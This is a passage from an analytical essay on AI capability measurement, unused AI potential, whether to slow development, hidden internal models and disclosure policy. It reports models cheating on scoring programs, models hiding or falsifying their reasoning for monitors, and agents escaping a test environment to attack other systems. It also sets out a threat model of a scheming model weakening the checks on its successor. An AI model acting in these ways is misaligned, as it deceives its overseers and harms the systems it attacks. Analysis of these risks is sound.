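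METR's choice of scaffold may also hide some of a model's ability. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, which is how many programmers use them. If those scaffolds work better than METR's own, its time horizons understate what models can do for the people who use them.

### Published studies of outdated models

Most people learn what AI can do from tests much less thorough than METR's. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviews the academic literature on how well language models do in medicine, law, programming, education and science. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 met the criteria for an evaluation of language models. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the model tested with the best one publicly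 available at the time of the test.

The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart. The median paper's gap was growing by about four points a year. Some papers had used an old model, and others had used a cheap one when a stronger model from the same family was already available.

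The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when their tests were run, so the researchers had to estimate the dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller because authors who record the date also choose models more carefully, or because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late, which would make their models look more outdated than they were.

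Papers often omit the settings as well. Only 21.2% of the papers that tested reasoning models reported anywhere in the text whether reasoning was switched on. In Calderon's study, frontier models missed about a tenth or about a third of the facts, depending on that setting. Yet the conclusions in an estimated 52.5% of abstracts were about AI in general rather than the particular model tested.

Several small losses can compound into a large one. If a test falls short in nine ways, each of which removes 10% of the remaining performance, the model will show 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what it could do. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example based on published results for fixing software bugs. In it, an old model with poor tools and no reasoning keeps only about 12% of the frontier score. The example treats the losses as independent, and some of its steps change the model as well as the setting,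 so the 12% is only an illustration.

The audit did not repeat any of the experiments, so it does not show how many conclusions a better test would overturn. If a paper found an old model good enough for some task, that conclusion will usually hold for the model's successors. Papers that found AI incapable are most at risk of being overturned. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

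### When tests overstate ability

A model can also look more capable than it is. The best-known cause is contamination, where the training data included the test questions and answers, so the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Nie's study shows how hard this is to prevent. Investors sometimes test a model by asking it to forecast past share prices as if it did not know the outcome. In the study, giving the models an earlier date removed most of their claims to know the outcome but did not change their accuracy, so recall could easily pass for forecasting skill.

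A badly chosen set of questions can have the same effect. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that the model had become less capable. Every number in the test was prime, and the model had switched from almost always answering "prime" to almost always answering "not prime". The first score therefore greatly overstated the model's ability to recognise primes, and the second was a poor measure of it.

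Models can also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores their work. METR's review of GPT-5 found many cases. If nobody reads what the model did, cheating counts as success, and better elicitation may make this problem worse by giving the model more attempts at finding a flaw.

Even an accurate score may not predict how well a model does other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes it easy to train and test models on them, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

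*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that models perform far worse on work inside the companies that build them than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam compared figures that OpenAI and Google have published on such work with the time horizons expected from the same models' scores on the Epoch index, at an 80% success rate. The expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

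The ratios depend on a conversion between scales, since Naam did not have METR's measurements for these models. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. The tasks themselves may explain part of the difference. METR's tasks have complete instructions and a solution that someone has usually reached, while an employee may leave out half of what the model needs to know or ask for something impossible. OpenAI could find out how much this matters by giving a sample of the failed tasks to skilled people outside the company, with the same instructions and files. If they failed nearly as often, the low figures would reflect how employees set the work more than the limits of the model.

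## How much of what AI can do goes unused, and does the gap make later change more sudden?

Writers on AI use the word "overhang" for two kinds of unused potential. A capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people and organisations actually do with them. A compute overhang is existing computing power that could be applied quickly once someone finds a better method or gets permission.

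The idea of a compute overhang is older. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who studied the risks of advanced AI, imagined a "computing overhang" in which chips got steadily cheaper before anyone could write software with human-like intelligence. Whoever then wrote that software could immediately run it on a vast number of cheap machines, and everyone else would have little time to adjust.

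Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped to popularise "capability overhang" around 2022. He meant skills that a model has but nobody has yet found a way to elicit. OpenAI later shifted the meaning towards abilities that people know about and neglect. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. In an essay published the same month, OpenAI compared what AI can do with the value people get from it, which is a wider gap because a company can use AI heavily and gain little. Neither definition is the same as underuse, because some of what a model can do is not worth doing.

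### How far use lags behind ability

OpenAI's January figures come from counting reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many tokens as the median user. Heavy users also used almost three times as many tokens per message, so they were asking more questions and harder ones.

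This doesn't show that the median user is missing anything, because even if everyone used ChatGPT exactly as much as was worthwhile, a programmer would still use far more reasoning than someone planning meals. The share of users who have never tried basic features is better evidence of underuse. Among business customers' staff who used ChatGPT in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search.

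OpenAI also compared Plus subscribers in more than 70 countries and found that those in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lowest-ranked. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI concedes that where $20 is a larger share of income, subscribers may be unusually keen, so the ranking is weak evidence of how most people in those countries use AI.

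OpenAI gains if people accept that they are using too little AI. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs its programme for governments, presented the country figures in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) alongside an expansion of that programme. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also described a mismatch between AI's abilities and people's shallow use of them. In September OpenAI wrote that its pricing lets customers "spend more as they find more value". The usage counts may be accurate, but OpenAI chose to interpret the differences as a shortfall.

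*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence by comparing three groups with access to the same product. It examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, among people who used either Codex or ChatGPT.

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Outside organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
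| OpenAI's staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, it would be similar across the groups. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and share working methods. An employee elsewhere may lack permission to connect an agent to the company's files, or have nobody to review its output.

OpenAI's staff also do work that suits Codex unusually well, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because its lawyers and recruiters switched too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that they did so around April 2026, and that the average one now generates more than 85% of their text with Codex. Shares of text exaggerate the change, because an agent may write thousands of lines to finish one job. Four of the study's six authors worked for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors.

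The best source on ordinary firms is *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), in which Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives from representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years.

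These economists work at universities and central banks and had no AI product to sell. But their survey predates most of 2026's growth in agents, and executives may not notice a small gain in productivity. The answers also do not show whether firms were neglecting something valuable or had tried AI and found it did not help much.

Part of the explanation is that AI often speeds up only one stage of a job. Suppose writing a program takes 40% of the time needed to release it, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing and approval. If an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job takes 60% + 4% = 64% as long as before, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. Most of any further gain would have to come from changing the other stages.

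### Use where access and cost hardly matter

OpenAI's researchers have the newest models and no limit on how much they use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In October the figure was $2,400, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises a November report by OpenAI. Some of this increase came from a switch to more expensive models.

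By mid-August the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent time, much of it in parallel, and that the figure measures running time, not output. Five hours spent on a hopeless approach add as much to the total as five hours of successful work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a later average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

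OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a task without human help, grouping tasks by how long a person would need to do them. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents may have improved, or researchers may have learned which tasks to give them, and OpenAI said its figures do not separate the two. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

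The researchers evidently value their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

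The spending figures also change how the January comparison should be read. In October, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agent time a day, almost ten times the median. That gap is wider than the one among Plus subscribers, even though it compares the median with a lower percentile, and it exists in a company with almost no barriers to use. OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, so their jobs differ, but so do the public's. Large differences between heavy and typical users are therefore a poor measure of how much AI capability goes unused.

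The change over time is better evidence of a lag. Within ten months, researchers with every advantage went from light use to relying on agents all day. Better models account for some of that, but the researchers also had to learn what to delegate and how to check the results. Firms with tighter budgets and stricter rules will probably take longer.

### Barely used or overrated?

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, argues in *The Overhang* (2026) that AI's existing abilities "are barely being used" and are often poorly understood. He asked GPT-6 Astra to turn *Zork*, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a three-dimensional one, and it did. When he asked for a trailer for his new book, Astra built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D design program he had not known it could operate, and delivered a film with voices and music 45 minutes later.

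Naam, who compared benchmarks with work inside AI companies, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. His ratios imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, while their benchmark scores would suggest more than six hours. If he is right, much of the supposed overhang is ability that models show only on tidy test questions.

Mollick and Naam measure different things, so a model can do weeks of work for Mollick and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised for an hour. Mollick chose the projects, could see what was wrong with the results, and asked for another version when he didn't like the first. He also reports his successes, so readers cannot tell how many such projects fail. Naam's figure is for an agent that must succeed unaided, four times out of five, on whatever tasks employees give it.

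How much use an unreliable agent is depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and the researcher redoes every failure. If checking takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends on average

0.33 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.95 hours

which saves about a third of the time. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 1.5 + 1.62 = 3.12 hours, and delegating is slower than doing the work. Delegation saves time only if checking takes less than the task's length multiplied by the success rate, or about 1.4 hours here.

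Mollick could judge a film trailer in under a minute, but a hospital may be right not to use an agent if a senior doctor has to review every line of its report. Some of the capability overhang therefore consists of abilities that would become useful only if models were more reliable or their work were easier to check. The rest is closer to underuse as defined for penicillin, because people could easily find out whether an agent would help but have never tried. Mollick's surprise at Blender suggests that even people who follow AI closely leave such experiments undone, though nobody has measured how large this second part is.

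### When a gap matters for speed

The gap grows whenever ability improves faster than use. OpenAI's January report cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Suppose what people do with AI doubles every twelve months. After two years, ability would have grown by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 10.8, and use by a factor of four, so the ratio of ability to use would be about 2.7 times what it was at the start.

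How suddenly use rises depends on how quickly the obstacles to it disappear. If it takes ten years to close that extra gap, use will grow about 10% a year faster than ability. If the obstacles all disappear within six months, use will have to rise almost fivefold in that time, instead of its usual 40% or so, because ability will have kept improving too.

Both growth rates in this example are guesses, and the real rates are changing. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, task length would double every 3.7 months, and the gap would widen 23-fold in two years. Use has also been growing quickly. The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, doubling about every two months. For now, that is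 faster than the assumed growth in ability, but it cannot last because the number of potential users is limited.

### Electric motors in factories

The best-known case of a technology's potential being realised slowly is the electrification of American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. Thomas Edison opened generating stations in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied slightly less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share reached about half around 1920 and more than three-quarters by 1929.

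In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Factories were often several storeys high to keep every machine close to the engine. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used a few large ones to turn the same shafts, and gained little.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. This meant redesigning the factory, and most owners already had a steam-powered one that still worked. David argued that replacing a serviceable plant was often unprofitable, so it made sense for many owners to wait. Electricity also became much cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories.

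Even this slow change sped up at the end. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of that acceleration. A gap can therefore build up for decades and then close fairly quickly, once the old buildings are due for replacement and people know what to build instead.

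Organisations can adopt AI without new buildings, and most offices already have the computers. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that the share of active users at outside organisations who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% ten months later. Factory motors took roughly a decade to spread by a similar amount. But using an agent once in a month is more like buying one motor than redesigning a factory. Reorganising jobs, approvals and responsibility around agents is slower, and the firm survey suggests that most companies had barely begun.

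### Two factoring records in sixteen days

Some overhangs disappear almost at once. The security of RSA encryption, like that of Clifford Cocks's version at GCHQ, depends on how hard it is to find two prime numbers from their product. The company RSA once published a list of such products as challenges. The largest that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long, a record that had stood since 2020.

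The factoring record fell twice in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with its agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. In both cases, agents adapted existing open-source software to run on the graphics chips used for AI, and ran it on otherwise idle machines.

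Factoring an 829-bit number, the 2020 record, took about 2,700 years of work by a single processor core. By the usual estimate, an 896-bit number takes nearly seven times as much computation. The method and the chips were therefore available before September, but nobody had been willing to spend months rewriting the software for little reward, as RSA had withdrawn its prizes in 2007. Agents made the rewriting much easier, and idle computing power became useful within weeks.

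There were no other obstacles. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers, and neither Lu nor Weis had to persuade customers or redesign a workplace. The lapse was fairly harmless, since a challenge number protects nothing. But Weis warned that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. Breaking one takes about thirty times as much computation as the September record, a large but affordable amount for a company with a data centre.

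A wide gap makes later change sudden when one obstacle causes most of it and something removes that obstacle everywhere at once. Change tends to be more gradual when there are many local obstacles, each requiring its own effort to remove. Agents complicate this distinction because they can do some of the adapting themselves. If they learn to connect old office systems as readily as they rewrote factoring software, some obstacles that now look local will turn out to have a common solution. Agents cannot take over a manager's responsibility for approving their work, so approval delays should shrink more slowly.

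### Would slowing development help?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worried that AI's ability to build its own successors would grow faster than people's ability to control them. He also pointed to a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage.

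When people asked for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous ones. Current models can do both, which makes them worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

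Slower progress would also give customers time to use what they already have. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that this would suit the companies that build frontier models, because their models have improved faster than customers can absorb them and demand for existing products could catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. These interests are a reason to let someone other than the developers set the pace, but they do not make the safety argument wrong.

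If AI's ability improved more slowly, how quickly use caught up would depend heavily on the size of the slowdown. If ability stopped improving entirely while use kept doubling every twelve months, the gap that had widened 2.7 times would return to its earlier size in about 17 months. If ability instead improved at half its earlier speed, doubling every 14 months, the gap would still shrink, but returning to its earlier size would take ten years.

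This assumes that use would keep growing without new models to attract attention, which it might not. More use would also bring more misuse, since criminals can also learn to get more from existing models. Safeguards have to improve faster than both use and misuse, and time alone will not ensure that, so Amodei's case depends on developers spending the time on safety.

The main argument against pausing AI development is that a pause could build up a compute overhang. OpenAI made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, reasoning that building powerful AI sooner would leave less unused computing power and so make progress more gradual. The company had an obvious interest in an argument for continuing development.

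Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and developers normally train each year's best model on a fixed share of it. Without a pause, their largest training run doubles in size each year. If governments ban larger runs for two years while factories keep making chips, the first run after the ban can be four times as large as the last one before it. Developers reach roughly the size they would have reached anyway, but in one step, and nobody has studied a model of intermediate size.

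The jump after a pause is smaller if the pause also discourages people from making chips. If the stock of chips grows by only 40% a year because developers have less use for them, it will about double in two years, and so will the largest possible training run. Developers will then be behind where they would have been without the pause. But research on better methods may continue during the pause, and any improvement would add to the jump. The dispute is therefore largely about what else would stop when training stopped, and the jump would be biggest after a ban that covered only the largest runs.

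OpenAI's experience in August is a small example of where computing power goes when a company restricts work on a model. On 7 August the company tightened security after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. According to OpenAI, increases for other models offset about 85% of that fall, so total use in the workloads it analysed hardly changed.

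OpenAI moved its chips to other models within a week, so they did not sit idle. This weakens the idea that a growing reserve of computing builds up for later use. Unused computing time also can't be saved, so only the chips themselves accumulate. But OpenAI could presumably move its chips back just as fast. This case also involved only one company restricting one kind of model for a few weeks, whereas a worldwide pause might leave much less permitted work to switch to.

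A permanent speed limit has a related weakness, because the temptation to cheat would grow every year. If developers may enlarge their training runs by only 40% a year while the stock of chips doubles every year, then after two years a developer that ignored the limit could train a model with about twice as much computation as rivals that obeyed it. Verification therefore becomes more important the longer the limit lasts. Governments could reduce the danger at the end of a pause by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages, or by tying each increase to what the latest model turns out to be able to do, so that someone has time to examine each model before a developer trains the next.

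## Could an AI company or a government hold dangerous capability out of view?

Officials can examine a model only if they know about it. A dangerous capability can stay hidden from them because the model's owner withholds it or has not recognised it. The law can make a company report the capabilities it knows about, but not those that nobody there has noticed.

### Models kept inside the company

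*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, says that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

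Public results support the claim about power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's October manuscripts also came from an unreleased model. The claim about control rests mostly on unnamed sources, who said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar point under his own name in September, when he wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

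OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it trained and used models itself. It said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Some delay before release is normal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Stix and colleagues expected that companies would eventually keep some of their best models internal for good, for two commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may earn its owner more by speeding up research than by serving customers, and competitors can't use or study a model that is never released. A company that holds a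 model back for stated safety reasons may therefore also profit from doing so. As with an idle patent, an outsider can't easily tell which motive matters more.

### Does keeping a model internal make it safer?

Withholding a model works best against misuse. The company knows its few thousand employees and can monitor them, and they are less likely than hundreds of millions of customers to include someone planning a cyberattack.

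Keeping a model from customers does much less to prevent loss of control, because a model that evades its developer's control is dangerous wherever it runs. Mills attributes the summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face to unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment to carry it out, so keeping the models from customers did not prevent the attack.

A model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Stix and colleagues say that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, even a harmful one. An internal model may also be able to read the company's secret code, start training runs or change the software that monitors it. Their main worry is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could help build its successor, and then pass those goals on or weaken the checks that would reveal them. They acknowledged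 in 2025 that they had little evidence of what companies did in practice. Since then OpenAI has handed much of its research to agents, so the opportunity they described now exists, though this doesn't show that any model has taken it.

Secrecy also concentrates power. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that if AI replaces most human researchers, a handful of people could decide which dangerous capabilities to develop, with few checks on them. Fewer employees would be left to object or talk to reporters.

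Finally, defenders cannot prepare for an ability they do not know about. Suppose a company has developed a dangerous ability, a less careful developer will reach it in eight months, and defenders need six months to get ready. If the company warns them at once, they will finish two months early. If it says nothing, they can start only when the second developer's model appears, and will be unprotected for six months.

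A company can warn defenders without releasing the model, as Anthropic did when it told HAWK's designers about the attack on their scheme. So while the risk of misuse is a good reason to keep some models from the public, it is a poor reason to hide their capabilities from the people who would have to defend against them. Some of Axios's sources favour keeping frontier models inside the companies and selling products based on them. That would share more of the benefits, but it would not reduce the risks of internal use and concentrated power.

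### Would a developer know what it has?

AI developers are more likely to overlook a capability than to leave it unused for the other reasons that held back penicillin and other discoveries, because training produces many abilities that nobody planned. Failure to notice explained little about why penicillin went unused.

Heavy internal use makes a dangerous capability less likely to go unnoticed in the fields where staff work. Programmers who use a model all day will soon find out whether it can break into computers. OpenAI saw early signs of this ability in Astra, which became the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. But few people at an AI company have any reason to ask a model about breeding viruses or manipulating a currency. The attack on HAWK also came from a field outside Anthropic's usual tests.

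Keeping a model internal also reduces the number of people who might discover by accident what it can do. Suppose a dangerous skill appears in one of every 10 million requests. If 5,000 employees each make 50 requests a day, it will appear about once every 40 days, or roughly twice if the model is replaced after three months. If 100 million customers each make one request a day, it will appear ten times a day. But releasing the model is a dangerous way to find out, since the person who discovers the skill may misuse it.

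Disbelief is probably a smaller problem than it was for Fermi's group, because AI researchers have seen so many surprising results. But their expectations can still lag behind progress. Mills's sources said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies.

Developers have enough computing power to look for almost any ability in a model, but they cannot always confirm that the ability is real. For example, a company cannot safely check a model's instructions for making a pathogen by following them. The company may therefore be unable to prove that the model has this ability, even though someone with a laboratory and no scruples could use it.

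Competition encourages developers to find abilities that customers will pay for. It gives them little reason to look for abilities useful only for causing harm, and finding one brings extra security, restrictions and delay. A company that chose not to look would save money, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the choice was deliberate. OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra is evidence against such wilful ignorance, at least for hacking, which the company already tested.

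Secrecy inside a company can add to the problem. If only a small, cleared team is allowed to use a new model, fewer specialists will try it, much as few French soldiers learned to use the mitrailleuse.

Leaks make it hard to hide what many employees know, as the Axios report shows. Other people can also notice what a model does outside the company. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. But neither leaks nor outside observation can reveal a capability that no one has seen or used.

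A developer is unlikely to overlook a broad and valuable ability in its model for long, but a narrow, harmful one could plausibly go unnoticed for months. Replacing the model would not remove the danger, since its successor will probably have the same ability.

### How the United States decides whether to disclose a flaw

Governments also hold dangerous capabilities out of view, and the United States has a formal procedure for deciding when to do so. Its intelligence agencies break into computers partly by using zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Telling the maker protects everyone who uses the software, but the agency loses a way in. According to *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026), some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them.

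The procedure is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter (United States Government, 2017) favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. A flaw qualifies for the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known, as the law firm Wiley explains in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The agency that finds one sends a description to a secretariat and recommends whether to disclose the flaw. Other interested agencies then agree or object.

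If government agencies disagree about whether to disclose a software flaw, a board of agency officials weighs the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations against the harm it could do. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether the maker could fix it. It votes if it cannot reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the White House. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

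AI changes the chance that somebody else finds the flaw, which is one of the main quantities in this judgement. If that chance is 5% a year, somebody else has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw within two years (1 − 0.95²). If AI tools raise it to 40% a year, the two-year chance is 64%, and an annual review comes too late to prevent much of the damage. These rates are invented, but the direction of the change is clear. Daniel and Healey argue that the coming surge in flaws found by AI requires changes to the process.

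The NSA is a major user of secret flaws and also heads the secretariat, a role that Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* describes as overseeing the process. The charter also allows agreements with private companies to limit what the government may disclose, which could matter when an AI developer reports a discovery in confidence. The charter was written for flaws in computer systems, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption, a question that became urgent in December.

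### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the ciphers or companies involved. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

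Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported a US warning about the threat quantum computing poses to encryption. A researcher in mathematical cryptography told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The officials probably did not mean that research, since the NSA referred to several companies and left its lattice-based standards unchanged (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

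Outsiders began to guess at the secret from technical guidance in which the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic library, inferred that someone had found a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key encryption. The list alone is weak evidence for this, because none of the methods on it had been approved for national security systems. But Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers call a method broken if any attack on it takes less work than it should, even if the attack is impractical.

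Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret, so public evidence would be missing whether or not the discoveries were serious.

There is a good case for withholding the attacks themselves. A software maker can often fix a flaw within days, but replacing a cipher throughout the economy takes years. An executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Publishing a practical attack now would give criminals a long time to use it. Even naming the cipher would show rivals which one to target with their own models.

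The case for withholding the names is weaker, because speculation pointed to elliptic curves within two days. That gave rivals a clue, but organisations still did not know which systems to replace first. On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods but named none of them. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade would cause new failures.

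Only people with access to classified information could say whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. A long silence would have a precedent, since GCHQ kept its public-key methods secret for more than two decades. If the NSA did know, its secrecy left everyone else less time to plan the change. The AI companies chose to tell the government what they had found, but a less responsible company could have kept quiet or sold the attack.

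### Could agencies use what companies give them?

An agency needs its own expertise to use a company's discovery. The NSA has that expertise in cryptography, and says it employs more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States. Few agencies have as much expertise in other fields.

Even an agency that understands a warning may be unable to act on it. In August, experts doubted the government's promises about Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating the response to software flaws found by AI (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). They thought it might help organisations decide which flaws to fix first, but the organisations would still have to fix them.

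An executive order in June also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check how it works.

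Thirty days is enough to run tests that already exist, but not to explore many new fields. Checking the AES attack alone took two Anthropic researchers nearly a month. Pre-release access may also miss any model that its developer never plans to release.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, count a model as deployed only when its developer makes it available to someone else, so developers don't have to publish a report on an individual model until they release it. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that both laws add separate duties for internal use. The European Union's AI Act works differently, and its code of practice sets out in more detail what signatories should do.

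| Law | What large developers must do about internal models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish how they assess risks from internal use, send the state a confidential summary every quarter, report serious incidents within 15 days, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | A register of developers, the underlying test results, and any independent check |
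| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and summarise in the same way, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and register every two years | Protection for whistleblowers, the underlying test results, any independent check, and models with no link to New York |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess risks throughout a model's life, report serious incidents, and describe their safety procedures in general terms | Detailed reports on models that never reach the market, and any independent check on whether a change to a model calls for a new assessment |

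Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether a model that fifty researchers use all day would count. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. It could retrain a model slightly every day, treat each change as minor, and end the quarter with a much more capable model than the one it assessed.

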